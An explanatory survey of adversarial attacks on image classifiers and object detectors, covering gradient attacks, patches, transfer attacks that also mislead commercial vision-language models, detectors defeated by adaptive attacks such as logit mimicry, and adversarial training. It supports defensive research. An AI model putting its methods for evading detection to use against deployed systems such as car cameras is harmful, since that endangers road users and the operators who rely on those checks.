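# Adversarial defences and detection methods for image classifiers, and why their guarantees have not scaled to object detectors

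## What are adversarial examples, and what does a defence have to achieve?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In images, the alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have known of this weakness in neural networks since 2013. Most early defences failed soon after publication, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019).

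Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Researchers have mathematically proved for some classifiers that no small alteration can change the label. A self-driving car needs an object detector, a more complicated system that finds every vehicle, pedestrian and sign in a scene. Proofs that trace every allowed alteration through the network's calculations have so far covered only small or simplified object detectors. Researchers have obtained more limited guarantees for full-size detectors by running them on many noisy or partly masked copies of the image.

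### What a classifier outputs

A classifier receives an image x as a list of numbers. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, the logits Z(x) in the notation of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017). The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers F(x) that add up to 1, and the label C(x) is the class with the largest of them. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the correct class gets a low score.

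### How attackers find adversarial examples

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to C(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still in the valid range.

Finding the exact smallest change that makes a deep network misclassify an image is intractable, so "Intriguing properties of neural networks" used an approximate method. It succeeded on every image tried, in every network studied. In one set of ordinary photographs, changes that are hard to see made a network label every image "ostrich".

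Adversarial changes can cause errors where larger random noise does not. On a small network for handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise of strength 0.1 caused no errors. Some of the altered images also misled other, separately trained networks. The proportion ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks.

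Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained adversarial examples using a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x. A perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by changing every value by exactly ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by εmn, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the mean absolute weight.

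A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 input values. Suppose the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and ε is 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale and hard to see. Changing every value by ε in the direction that lowers the score shifts it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If a two-class model switches class at zero and had chosen "cat" with a score of 0.9, it now chooses the other class, although no single pixel has changed visibly. A random pattern of +ε and −ε would typically shift the score by only about 0.02, because the contributions mostly cancel. For the same ε and average weight size, an attacker can shift the score further on a larger image because it has more pixels.

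Deep networks are not linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates the loss. Its weights are the gradient, which records how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. Applying the linear recipe to the gradient gives the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where y is the correct label. The gradient costs one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, this single step made one network mislabel 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. (A change of that size is visible, though people can still read the digits.) On GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier of the time, Goodfellow and colleagues changed a label with an ε equal to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

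Researchers still dispute whether linearity is the cause. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the space of possible images into regions and computes a linear function within each. If the explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the line from the image to its adversarial version crosses more region boundaries than a line in a random direction.

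More recent theory gives the linear account some support. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied untrained two-class convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, with random weights. They proved that one gradient step flips the label with probability at least 0.95. For typical images, the length of that step is, up to a constant factor, the length of the image vector divided by the square root of the number of inputs. The proof shows that the gradient hardly changes over so short a distance, which means the network is nearly linear there. It covers smooth activation functions but not ReLU, so it does not directly contradict the 2019 measurements. Bad training is therefore probably not the whole cause, and a linear approximation seems good enough for an attack even where it describes the network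 poorly.

### Projected gradient descent

One large step is crude where the loss curves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attack as a constrained maximisation:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S.

Here θ stands for the network's weights, which the attacker leaves alone, and S is the set of allowed perturbations. Their method for solving it, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps:

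xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

The attack starts from a random point inside the allowed set and computes the gradient there. It moves every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has strayed too far. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, for instance, a value that starts 5 steps above the original goes to 7, then to 9, and the projection returns it to 8. The attacker repeats this until the loss stops rising, and can begin again from another random point if the label is still correct. (The name says "descent" because the procedure descends on the negative of the loss.)

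PGD may miss the worst alteration because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist. Adversarial training is a defence that performs the same maximisation inside the training loop.

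A failed attack does not prove that no attack exists, and this problem recurs throughout research on adversarial defences. Researchers can estimate average performance by taking the mean over a few hundred or thousand sampled cases, but they have no comparable method for the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker searches for it deliberately.

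### Threat models

An attacker who may repaint the whole picture can always change the label, so a claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the same headings among others. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack), which is harder to achieve.

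The attacker's capabilities are usually specified as a perturbation budget ε, the largest change that the threat model allows, and a norm that measures the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by that amount, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is much smaller by that measure, but it lets the attacker change one value by half the brightness range if the others stay the same. A defence against one budget therefore need not hold against the other, and an attack that exceeds the stated budget does not refute the defence.

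Researchers do not expect real attackers to obey such norms. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded threat model highly limited but defend it because it is exact enough to test, and because a model that fails against tiny perturbations will almost certainly fail against less constrained attackers. However, resistance to tiny perturbations does not establish resistance to anything larger.

In a patch attack, the attacker may change pixels by any amount, but only inside a small region of the image. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes a printed sticker that does this. A classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but when the sticker was placed on the table, it answered "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker works in many scenes, and the attacker doesn't need to know the lighting or the camera angle. Patches are the more plausible threat to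 cameras, as *DPatch* (2018) points out, because an attacker can rarely adjust every pixel that a car's camera records but can put an object, such as an altered road sign, in front of it.

A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker has neither but can still query the model. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) calls a black-box attack score-based if it uses the confidence scores the model returns, and decision-based if it uses only the label. In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't query the target but builds the adversarial example on a substitute model and relies on it to fool the target too. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) shows that this still works on commercial systems, using images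 built on public models to mislead GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, among others.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as much as knowledge of the network. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with full knowledge of the defence. Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows everything about a system except the key, and Carlini and colleagues apply the same assumption to adversarial defences. Under their rule, a defence may draw fresh random numbers for each image, but it may not rely on its design staying secret. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a lower minimum, in which the attacker knows the architecture and the training algorithm and can query the model.

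In practice, designers are poor judges of their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had already attempted adaptive evaluations. No single attack strategy would have worked on all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues doubt that this kind of testing can be automated.

### Three aims of a defence

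A defence may add an adversarial-input detector, which flags images as attacked so that the system can refuse to act on them. The detector can miss attacks or raise false alarms on ordinary images, and either error rate means little without the other. Carlini and Wagner describe how researchers turned to detection because classifying adversarial examples correctly had proved so difficult. An adaptive attacker must then cause a wrong label without triggering the detector, and can include both goals in the loss that the attack optimises. Designers must also decide what the system does after it rejects an image, since a car, for example, still has to steer and brake without that camera frame.

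A more demanding aim is to classify the altered image correctly, so that a cat with adversarial noise is still labelled a cat. A classifier that does this needs no fallback. The evidence for such a defence is usually that attacks on it failed, and this evidence is only as strong as the attacks were.

The third aim is to prove that no allowed alteration matters. For a given image x and budget ε, the defender shows that

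C(x′) = C(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Such a proof is called a certificate. If each of 3,072 values can take 17 levels, from eight steps below the original to eight above, there are about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible images. That is too many to check one by one, so the proof has to cover them all together. Some methods rely on random sampling, and their certificates hold only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. A certificate applies to one image, one norm and one budget, and it establishes only that the label stays the same, even if that label is wrong.

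### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Three measures correspond to these kinds of evidence. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after a stated attack. Certified accuracy is the share that it gets right and that also has a certificate at the stated budget. The table shows an invented test on ten images, with the same budget throughout.

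| Images | Right when unaltered | Right after PGD | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5–6 | yes | yes | no |
| 7–9 | yes | no | no |
| 10 | no | no | yes |
| **Accuracy** | **clean: 90%** | **robust: 60%** | **certified: 40%** |

Images 5 and 6 are undecided because PGD found no adversarial example for them and the proof method found no proof. A stronger attack might break them, or a sharper proof might certify them, so the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed alteration is between 40% and 60%. Robust accuracy is an upper bound on this share, and certified accuracy is a lower bound. Image 10 has a certificate but counts towards neither figure, because the model gives it the same wrong label throughout the allowed range.

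A model can also gain robust accuracy by giving up clean accuracy. RobustBench, the most widely used public ranking of robust classifiers, tests them with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack but lists no ordinary models for comparison. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds them. The newest robust models are closer to ordinary models in clean accuracy than early robust models were, but the gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes.

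### What an object detector outputs

An object detector produces a list whose length depends on the scene. Each entry has a box (four numbers that fix its position and size), a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In common designs, the network first proposes many candidate boxes, often thousands, across the whole image. A confidence threshold, say 0.5, removes those with low scores. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, discards every other box of that class that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box still left until it has processed them all. Some newer designs learn to avoid duplicates and skip this step.

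Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. If two boxes are each 100 × 100 pixels and one is shifted 20 pixels sideways from the other, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000 in total, so their IoU is 0.67. NMS with a limit of 0.5 would remove the lower-scoring one. IoU is also used to judge whether a reported box is correct. Under a common convention, the box must have the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box, and each true object can match only one report.

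Plain accuracy does not fit such output, because an object detector can miss objects and can also report objects that are not there. The standard score is mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the object detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold tends to raise recall and lets in more false reports. Average precision summarises this trade for one class, as the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the mean over all classes. (Some benchmarks also average over several IoU requirements.)

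Suppose a scene contains two pedestrians and the object detector reports three boxes: a correct one at confidence 0.9, a false one at 0.7 and a correct one at 0.6. Accepting only the first box finds one pedestrian at a precision of 1. Finding the second pedestrian requires accepting all three boxes, which lowers the precision to 2/3. Each pedestrian accounts for half the recall, so the average precision is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/3, or about 0.83.

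## Can adversarial images be detected and rejected?

An adversarial-input detector gives each image a suspicion score and rejects the image if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attacked images that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary images that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUC, which is the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random ordinary one, so an AUC of 50% is no better than chance.

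Many of these tests flag more than 95% of the attacks their designers tried, but very few have still detected attacks at a useful rate when the attacker knows about the test.

### How the tests decide

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) sorts detection tests by technique, and a few ideas recur among them. The most direct is to train a second network to tell attacked images from the originals. The designer generates adversarial examples for the classifier and trains the second network on either the images themselves or the outputs of the classifier's hidden layers. In a variant, the classifier gets one extra class for attacked images.

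Statistical tests measure how unusual an image is for the label it received. They usually work on hidden features, the numbers h(x) that the classifier computes in one of its later layers. Kernel density estimation compares these with the features of training images:

KDE(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²), summed over all s in Xₜ.

Here t is the predicted label, Xₜ is the set of training images with that label, and σ is a width that the designer chooses. A training image with similar features adds almost 1 to the sum and a distant one adds almost nothing, so a low value is suspicious. A test based on the Mahalanobis distance uses only the mean μₜ of the class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together:

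M(x) = (h(x) − μₜ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μₜ).

A deviation adds more to M in features that vary little among ordinary images. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a shift of 0.5 adds 0.25 to M in the first and 25 in the second. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours to estimate how many independent directions the data fill around it. Its designers expected higher values around adversarial examples. Work such as *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) still uses both LID and the Mahalanobis distance as baselines.

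Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the original image and on a simplified version, made for example by smoothing the image or reducing the number of brightness levels, and compares the two predictions. The score is ‖F(x) − F(squeeze(x))‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. If "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and "cat" rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the score is 1.4, out of a maximum of 2.

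MagNet (2017) detects adversarial images by their reconstruction error. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, trained only on ordinary images. An image that the autoencoder rebuilds badly is probably unlike the training data. However, an attacker can try to fool the classifier while also keeping the reconstruction error low. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) argues that tests using this error to recognise AI-generated pictures have the same weakness.

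### Ten methods against three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods from the first seven papers on detection, using CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They tested each method against three kinds of attacker where the comparison made sense. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a test exists and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows every parameter of the classifier and the test. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of test and how the designers trained it, but must train a substitute on other data.

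Carlini and Wagner used targeted attacks that minimised the ℓ2 length of the change to the image, so the average length attacks needed shows how much a defence helped. Without a defence, this average was 2.05 on MNIST. For the perfect-knowledge attacks, they typically combined the classifier and the detection test into one loss. Several of the detection methods use principal component analysis (PCA), which rewrites data as a mixture of fixed patterns, ordered by how much of the variation each explains.

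| Method | Zero-knowledge attacker | Perfect-knowledge attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for attacked images | MNIST: 98.5% flagged. CIFAR-10: 70% flagged at 40% false positives | Always succeeds; MNIST length 2.26 |
| Second network on the image | MNIST: 98% accuracy. CIFAR-10: 70% flagged at 40% false positives | Always succeeds; MNIST length 2.31 |
| Second network on hidden layers | CIFAR-10: 81% flagged at 28% false positives | Succeeds; CIFAR-10 length rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
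| PCA of the pixels | Works on MNIST, no signal on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST |
| Classifier limited to the leading PCA patterns | – | MNIST: easier to attack than an ordinary convolutional network |
| PCA of hidden layers | False positives of 92% (MNIST) and 98% (CIFAR-10) | – |
| Maximum mean discrepancy between sets of images | Misses a set of 100 attacked MNIST images and 10,000 from CIFAR-10 | – |
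| Kernel density estimation | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds; MNIST length 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | 75% (MNIST) and 95% (CIFAR-10) flagged | 98% succeed; length 3.68 (MNIST), 1.1 (CIFAR-10) |
| Blurring before classification | Undoes 80% of low-confidence attacks | Succeeds with no extra length |

Detectors that used a second network were the least effective group. They had flagged nearly all attacks made with older methods such as the fast gradient sign method, but an attack that can fool the classifier can evidently fool the detector at the same time.

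PCA of the pixels found a real difference between adversarial and clean images on MNIST, but only because the border pixels of the digit images are almost always exactly zero and standard attacks leave them slightly above zero. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged, and CIFAR-10 images have no such border. Kernel density estimation had a more basic problem on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density than the images they came from.

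The dropout test lasted longest. Dropout switches off random parts of the network, and the test measures how much the predictions F_r(x) vary over about 30 random runs:

U(x) = average of ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖average of F_r(x)‖².

If all the runs agree, U is 0. A first perfect-knowledge attack left 60% of the adversarial examples detectable, which might have been mistaken for a success for the defence, but the attack's loss function was poorly suited to the optimiser. A second attack, which looked for one change that fooled many random versions of the network at once, succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed about five times the usual change, though people still could not see it. Carlini and Wagner considered this defence the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

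Keeping the parameters secret added little protection. Against the extra-class method, attacks built on a substitute model succeeded 98% of the time, and the average length of the change to the image was 5.3, compared with 5.1 when there was no defence. Against the dropout test, 90% of such attacks succeeded, and 98% did when the change was 15% longer.

### The noise-response test and logit mimicry

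Carlini and Wagner thought randomness was the most promising direction, and in 2019 Roth and colleagues proposed a test built on it. They observed that adversarial changes are fragile. Random noise partly undoes them, and the score of the true class recovers. Let ŷ be the predicted label, y any other label, Z the logits and δ random noise. The test computes how far y gains on ŷ when noise is added:

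g_y(x, δ) = [Z_y(x + δ) − Z_ŷ(x + δ)] − [Z_y(x) − Z_ŷ(x)].

The test subtracts from g_y its mean on ordinary images, divides by the standard deviation, and averages the result over many noisy copies of the image. If this average reaches a threshold for any label y, the test flags the image and predicts y as the true class.

For example, an attacker might alter an image of a cat so that the classifier's logits are 10 for "dog" and 7 for "cat". With noise added, the average logits become 8 for "dog" and 9 for "cat". The "cat" logit has gone from 3 below the "dog" logit to 1 above it, so g is 4. If g has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 for ordinary "dog" images, this image is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean.

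Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, reproduced the test on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. It flagged more than 98% of standard attacks at a 5% false positive rate, except at the weakest noise level. They then designed the logit-mimicry attack, in which the attacker records the average logits of ordinary images in the target class, with and without noise, and looks for a change that makes the altered image reproduce both. Against this attack, the true positive rate fell to 2.2% or less. A simpler attack, designed only to keep the wrong label stable under noise, left about half or more of the images detectable, so a weak adaptive attack would again have made the test appear sound.

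Hosseini and colleagues also tried to repair the defence. They trained a small network on the logits of mimicry examples, and it flagged 62.7% of them at a 5% false positive rate. When they attacked this network directly, the detection rate dropped to 1.7%. After many rounds of alternating between attacking and retraining, the final network still caught only 2.9%. They concluded that logits cannot be used to separate attacked images from ordinary ones. Their experiments covered only one architecture and one dataset, which is weak support for such a general claim, but accurate classification does not require logits to change in any particular way when noise is added, so an attacker can imitate the change seen in ordinary images.

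### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason to distrust strong claims about detection. The paper covers defences that can either label an image or reject it. Such a defence is robust on an image x at budget ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects each altered version within ε. Tramèr shows how to turn any such robust defence into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2.

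Suppose the defence is robust when each pixel value may change by up to 8 brightness steps, and an attacker now changes each value by at most 4. The new classifier receives the altered image x̂ and works as follows:

1. It runs the defence on x̂. If the defence accepts, the label is correct, because x̂ is well within 8 steps of x.
2. If the defence rejects, the classifier searches all images within 4 steps of x̂ for one that the defence accepts, and returns the label of that image.

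The search always finds something, because the original x is within 4 steps of x̂ and the defence accepts it. It may find some other image x′ first. But x′ is at most 4 steps from x̂, and x̂ is at most 4 steps from x, so x′ is at most 8 steps from x. Within that distance the defence accepts an image only if it labels it correctly, so the returned label is right. (Error-correcting codes work in a similar way: a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.)

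The classifier is explicit but far too slow to run, since even a CIFAR-10 image has too many neighbours to check one by one.

Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any image that has a neighbour within ε/2 with a different label. If an attacked image at distance ε from x were accepted with the wrong label, the point halfway between them would be within ε/2 of both and would need both the right label and the wrong one, which is impossible. This construction is also slow, and it rejects ordinary images on which the classifier is not robust, so clean accuracy drops to the level of robust accuracy.

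Tramèr used the result to check published claims. Those for the Mahalanobis test implied at least 81% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at ε = 20/255. A classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255 would then exist, but the best known one reached 59%. The claims for feature squeezing implied 67% on large photographs, where the best classifier at half the budget reached 54%, and those for LID implied 99% on MNIST, where the best reached 72%. Of the 14 defences, 12 implied a breakthrough in classification that their designers had not claimed. Most of these designers had tested only fixed attacks.

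Passing this check is weak evidence that a defence works, though. The noise-response test of Roth and colleagues was one of the two defences that passed, but logit mimicry defeated it. Its figures implied a robust accuracy of only 66%, compared with 79% for the best classifier.

Certified defences fit the theory closely. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had 39% certified accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and a certified defence with rejection had 37% at 8/255. The option to reject therefore about doubles the budget at similar certified accuracy.

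The main question the theorem leaves open is whether a fast adversarial-input detector might exist even if every equally robust classifier is too slow to run. Tramèr doubts it, because current classifiers seem to lack data more than computing power. For example, adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but much less on new ones.

The proof also does not cover patch attacks, because it relies on adding two distances, and two patches in different places do not add up to one larger patch. It applies to detectors that judge one image at a time, so it does not directly cover tests on whole batches.

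### The methods of 2026

High scores on standard attacks are still common. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports accuracy and AUC mostly between 98% and 99% over six attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUCs of 88% to 98% over four well-known attacks on CIFAR-10. *VALD* (2026), a defence for models that answer questions about images, is tested against three published attacks in their standard form. Standard attacks are not designed to evade the detector, so these results fall in the same category as Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge results.

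Some detectors also use diffusion models, which learn to produce images by removing noise in steps. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, describe one such detector as vulnerable to adaptive attacks that also use diffusion. Their own method compares a batch of images, rather than a single image, with a stored set of ordinary images. It measures how widely the hidden features spread and how they respond to noise. To set the threshold, it shuffles the two sets together many times and records how large a difference arises by chance, which keeps the false-alarm rate at a chosen level.

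Earlier batch tests used maximum mean discrepancy, which mainly compares averages. An improved version that works on hidden features caught 91% of batches of 100 attacked images but only 59% of batches of 20. Zhou and colleagues report near-perfect detection with ten images at ε = 4/255, and robustness to their own adaptive attack. No independent attack has yet confirmed that robustness. Their test also reacts to any change in the images, hostile or not, as they acknowledge, so a car driving from sunlight into a tunnel could trigger it.

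Vision-language models can also help detect adversarial images. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses a CLIP-style model, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text, to compare each image with 70 general prompts about subjects such as animals, vehicles and scenes. A small network then judges whether the image is adversarial from 43 numbers that describe the pattern of scores and its stability under slight shifts and blurs. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was between 97% and 100% for standard attacks. When the attack took the detector into account, the average AUC fell to 79.3%, compared with 66% to 69% for LID, Mahalanobis distance and two similar tests.

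Even 79.3% may be generous. A second paper, *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), attacked a simplified Mahalanobis test on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. The test's AUC fell to 0.55%, which means that almost every attacked image looked more normal than the ordinary ones. The two experiments used different networks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but so large a gap suggests that the vision-language study used a weaker attack.

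*Learning to Verify* has the more convincing evaluation. Its defence leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a copy of it, the verifier, to recover the correct label from images that fool the classifier and are also hard for the verifier. The suspicion score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's label. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, about 57% of successful adversarial examples got past the verifier, compared with 98% to 100% for four older tests that Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked in the same way. About 5.5% of ordinary images raised a false alarm. At a 1% false positive rate, the verifier caught only 22% of the attacks.

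Under an ℓ2 attack of length up to 3.0, which it had not been trained on, the verifier let through 96% of the adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 but only 38% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. Training against attacks accounts for nearly all of the benefit, since 99.8% got through without it. The verifier learns to classify attacked images correctly, so it is in effect a robust classifier used to detect attacks. This fits Tramèr's result well, because the recent method that best withstood a direct attack gets its strength from robust classification.

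### False alarms and rejected frames

Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, but even that rate produces frequent false alarms on video. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so at 1% the test raises 1,080 false alarms an hour for each camera, or one every 3.3 seconds on average. At the 5% rate used in several of the studies above, it raises 5,400 an hour.

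Most alarms would be false because real attacks are presumably rare. If one frame in a million is attacked, and a test catches every attack but also flags 1% of clean frames, about one alarm in 10,000 is genuine. For video at 30 frames per second, limiting false alarms to one an hour would require a false positive rate below 0.001%. CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images are too few to measure a rate that low.

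A car could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting. Three consecutive false alarms would occur about once in nine hours if errors were independent, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so an unusual but harmless scene may trigger the test for as long as it stays in view. The full vision-language test also processes only about 34 images a second on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, which is barely enough for one camera.

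A car that rejects a frame still has to decide how to drive. If it rejects only one, it can use its last estimate of where everything is, since at 30 metres a second it travels only one metre between frames. That estimate is no longer enough if an altered road sign causes every frame to be rejected for two seconds, during which the car travels 60 metres. The car could rely on other cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) if they cover the same area and can supply the missing information. Radar, for example, can detect an object ahead but can't read a sign.

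The system can also try to recover the correct label. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) attacks the flagged image a second time to move it out of the wrong class. This can only help with images the test caught. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with standard attacks, the test caught 77.5% of attacked images and the whole system labelled 74.5% correctly.

The car's remaining choice is to slow down or stop, which an attacker can exploit. Under Tramèr's definition, rejecting an altered image always counts as a success for the defence. But an attacker who wants cars to brake on a motorway needs only an image that the test rejects, which is much easier to make than one that fools both the classifier and the test.

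## Which classifier defences survive attacks designed against them?

Adversarial training is the main defence that has kept a substantial part of its robustness under repeated attack. Most defences that alter the image before classification, or that disrupt the attacker's gradient calculation, lost much or all of their robustness when other researchers designed attacks against them.

### Adversarial training

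Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss low on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss low on the worst allowed version of each image. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over θ: E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the weights, S is the set of allowed perturbations, and E is the average over labelled images (x, y). The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on its results. A single training step runs as follows:

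1. The program draws a batch of training images with their labels.
2. It moves each image to a random starting point within the perturbation budget.
3. It holds the weights fixed and runs PGD on each image. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255.
4. It computes the loss on the altered images, using the correct labels, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights.
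5. It moves the weights a little against this gradient and discards the altered images. The next time an image comes up, the attack on it starts afresh against the changed network.

Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, shows that step 5 reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, even though the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Neither condition holds exactly here, because ReLU networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD only approximates the maximum. In the experiments, the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

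The attack in step 3 has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 8/255, the network learned to handle the narrow set of images this one-step attack produces and had no robustness against PGD. The network also has to be large. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task sometimes assigned every image to the same class when trained with PGD.

The wide CIFAR-10 network tested by Mądry and colleagues had 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained version had 56.1% accuracy against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. They called this significant but "still far from satisfactory".

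### TRADES

Two kinds of image count as errors when an attacker is present. Some are wrong even without an attack, and others are right but lie so close to the boundary between two classes that an allowed change carries them across. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a training loss called TRADES with a separate term for each:

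minimise over θ: E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ], with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. The first term rewards correct labels on unaltered images. The second, weighted by 1/λ, penalises any difference between the predictions for an image and for its worst altered version, regardless of the correct label.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the penalty as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ:

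KL = Σ pᵢ(x′) · log( pᵢ(x′) / pᵢ(x) ).

Suppose a two-class network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the altered one. The loss on the original is −log 0.9, or 0.11. The divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or 0.31, and multiplying it by a weight of 6 gives 1.87. The network still classifies both images correctly, but most of the training loss comes from the drop in confidence.

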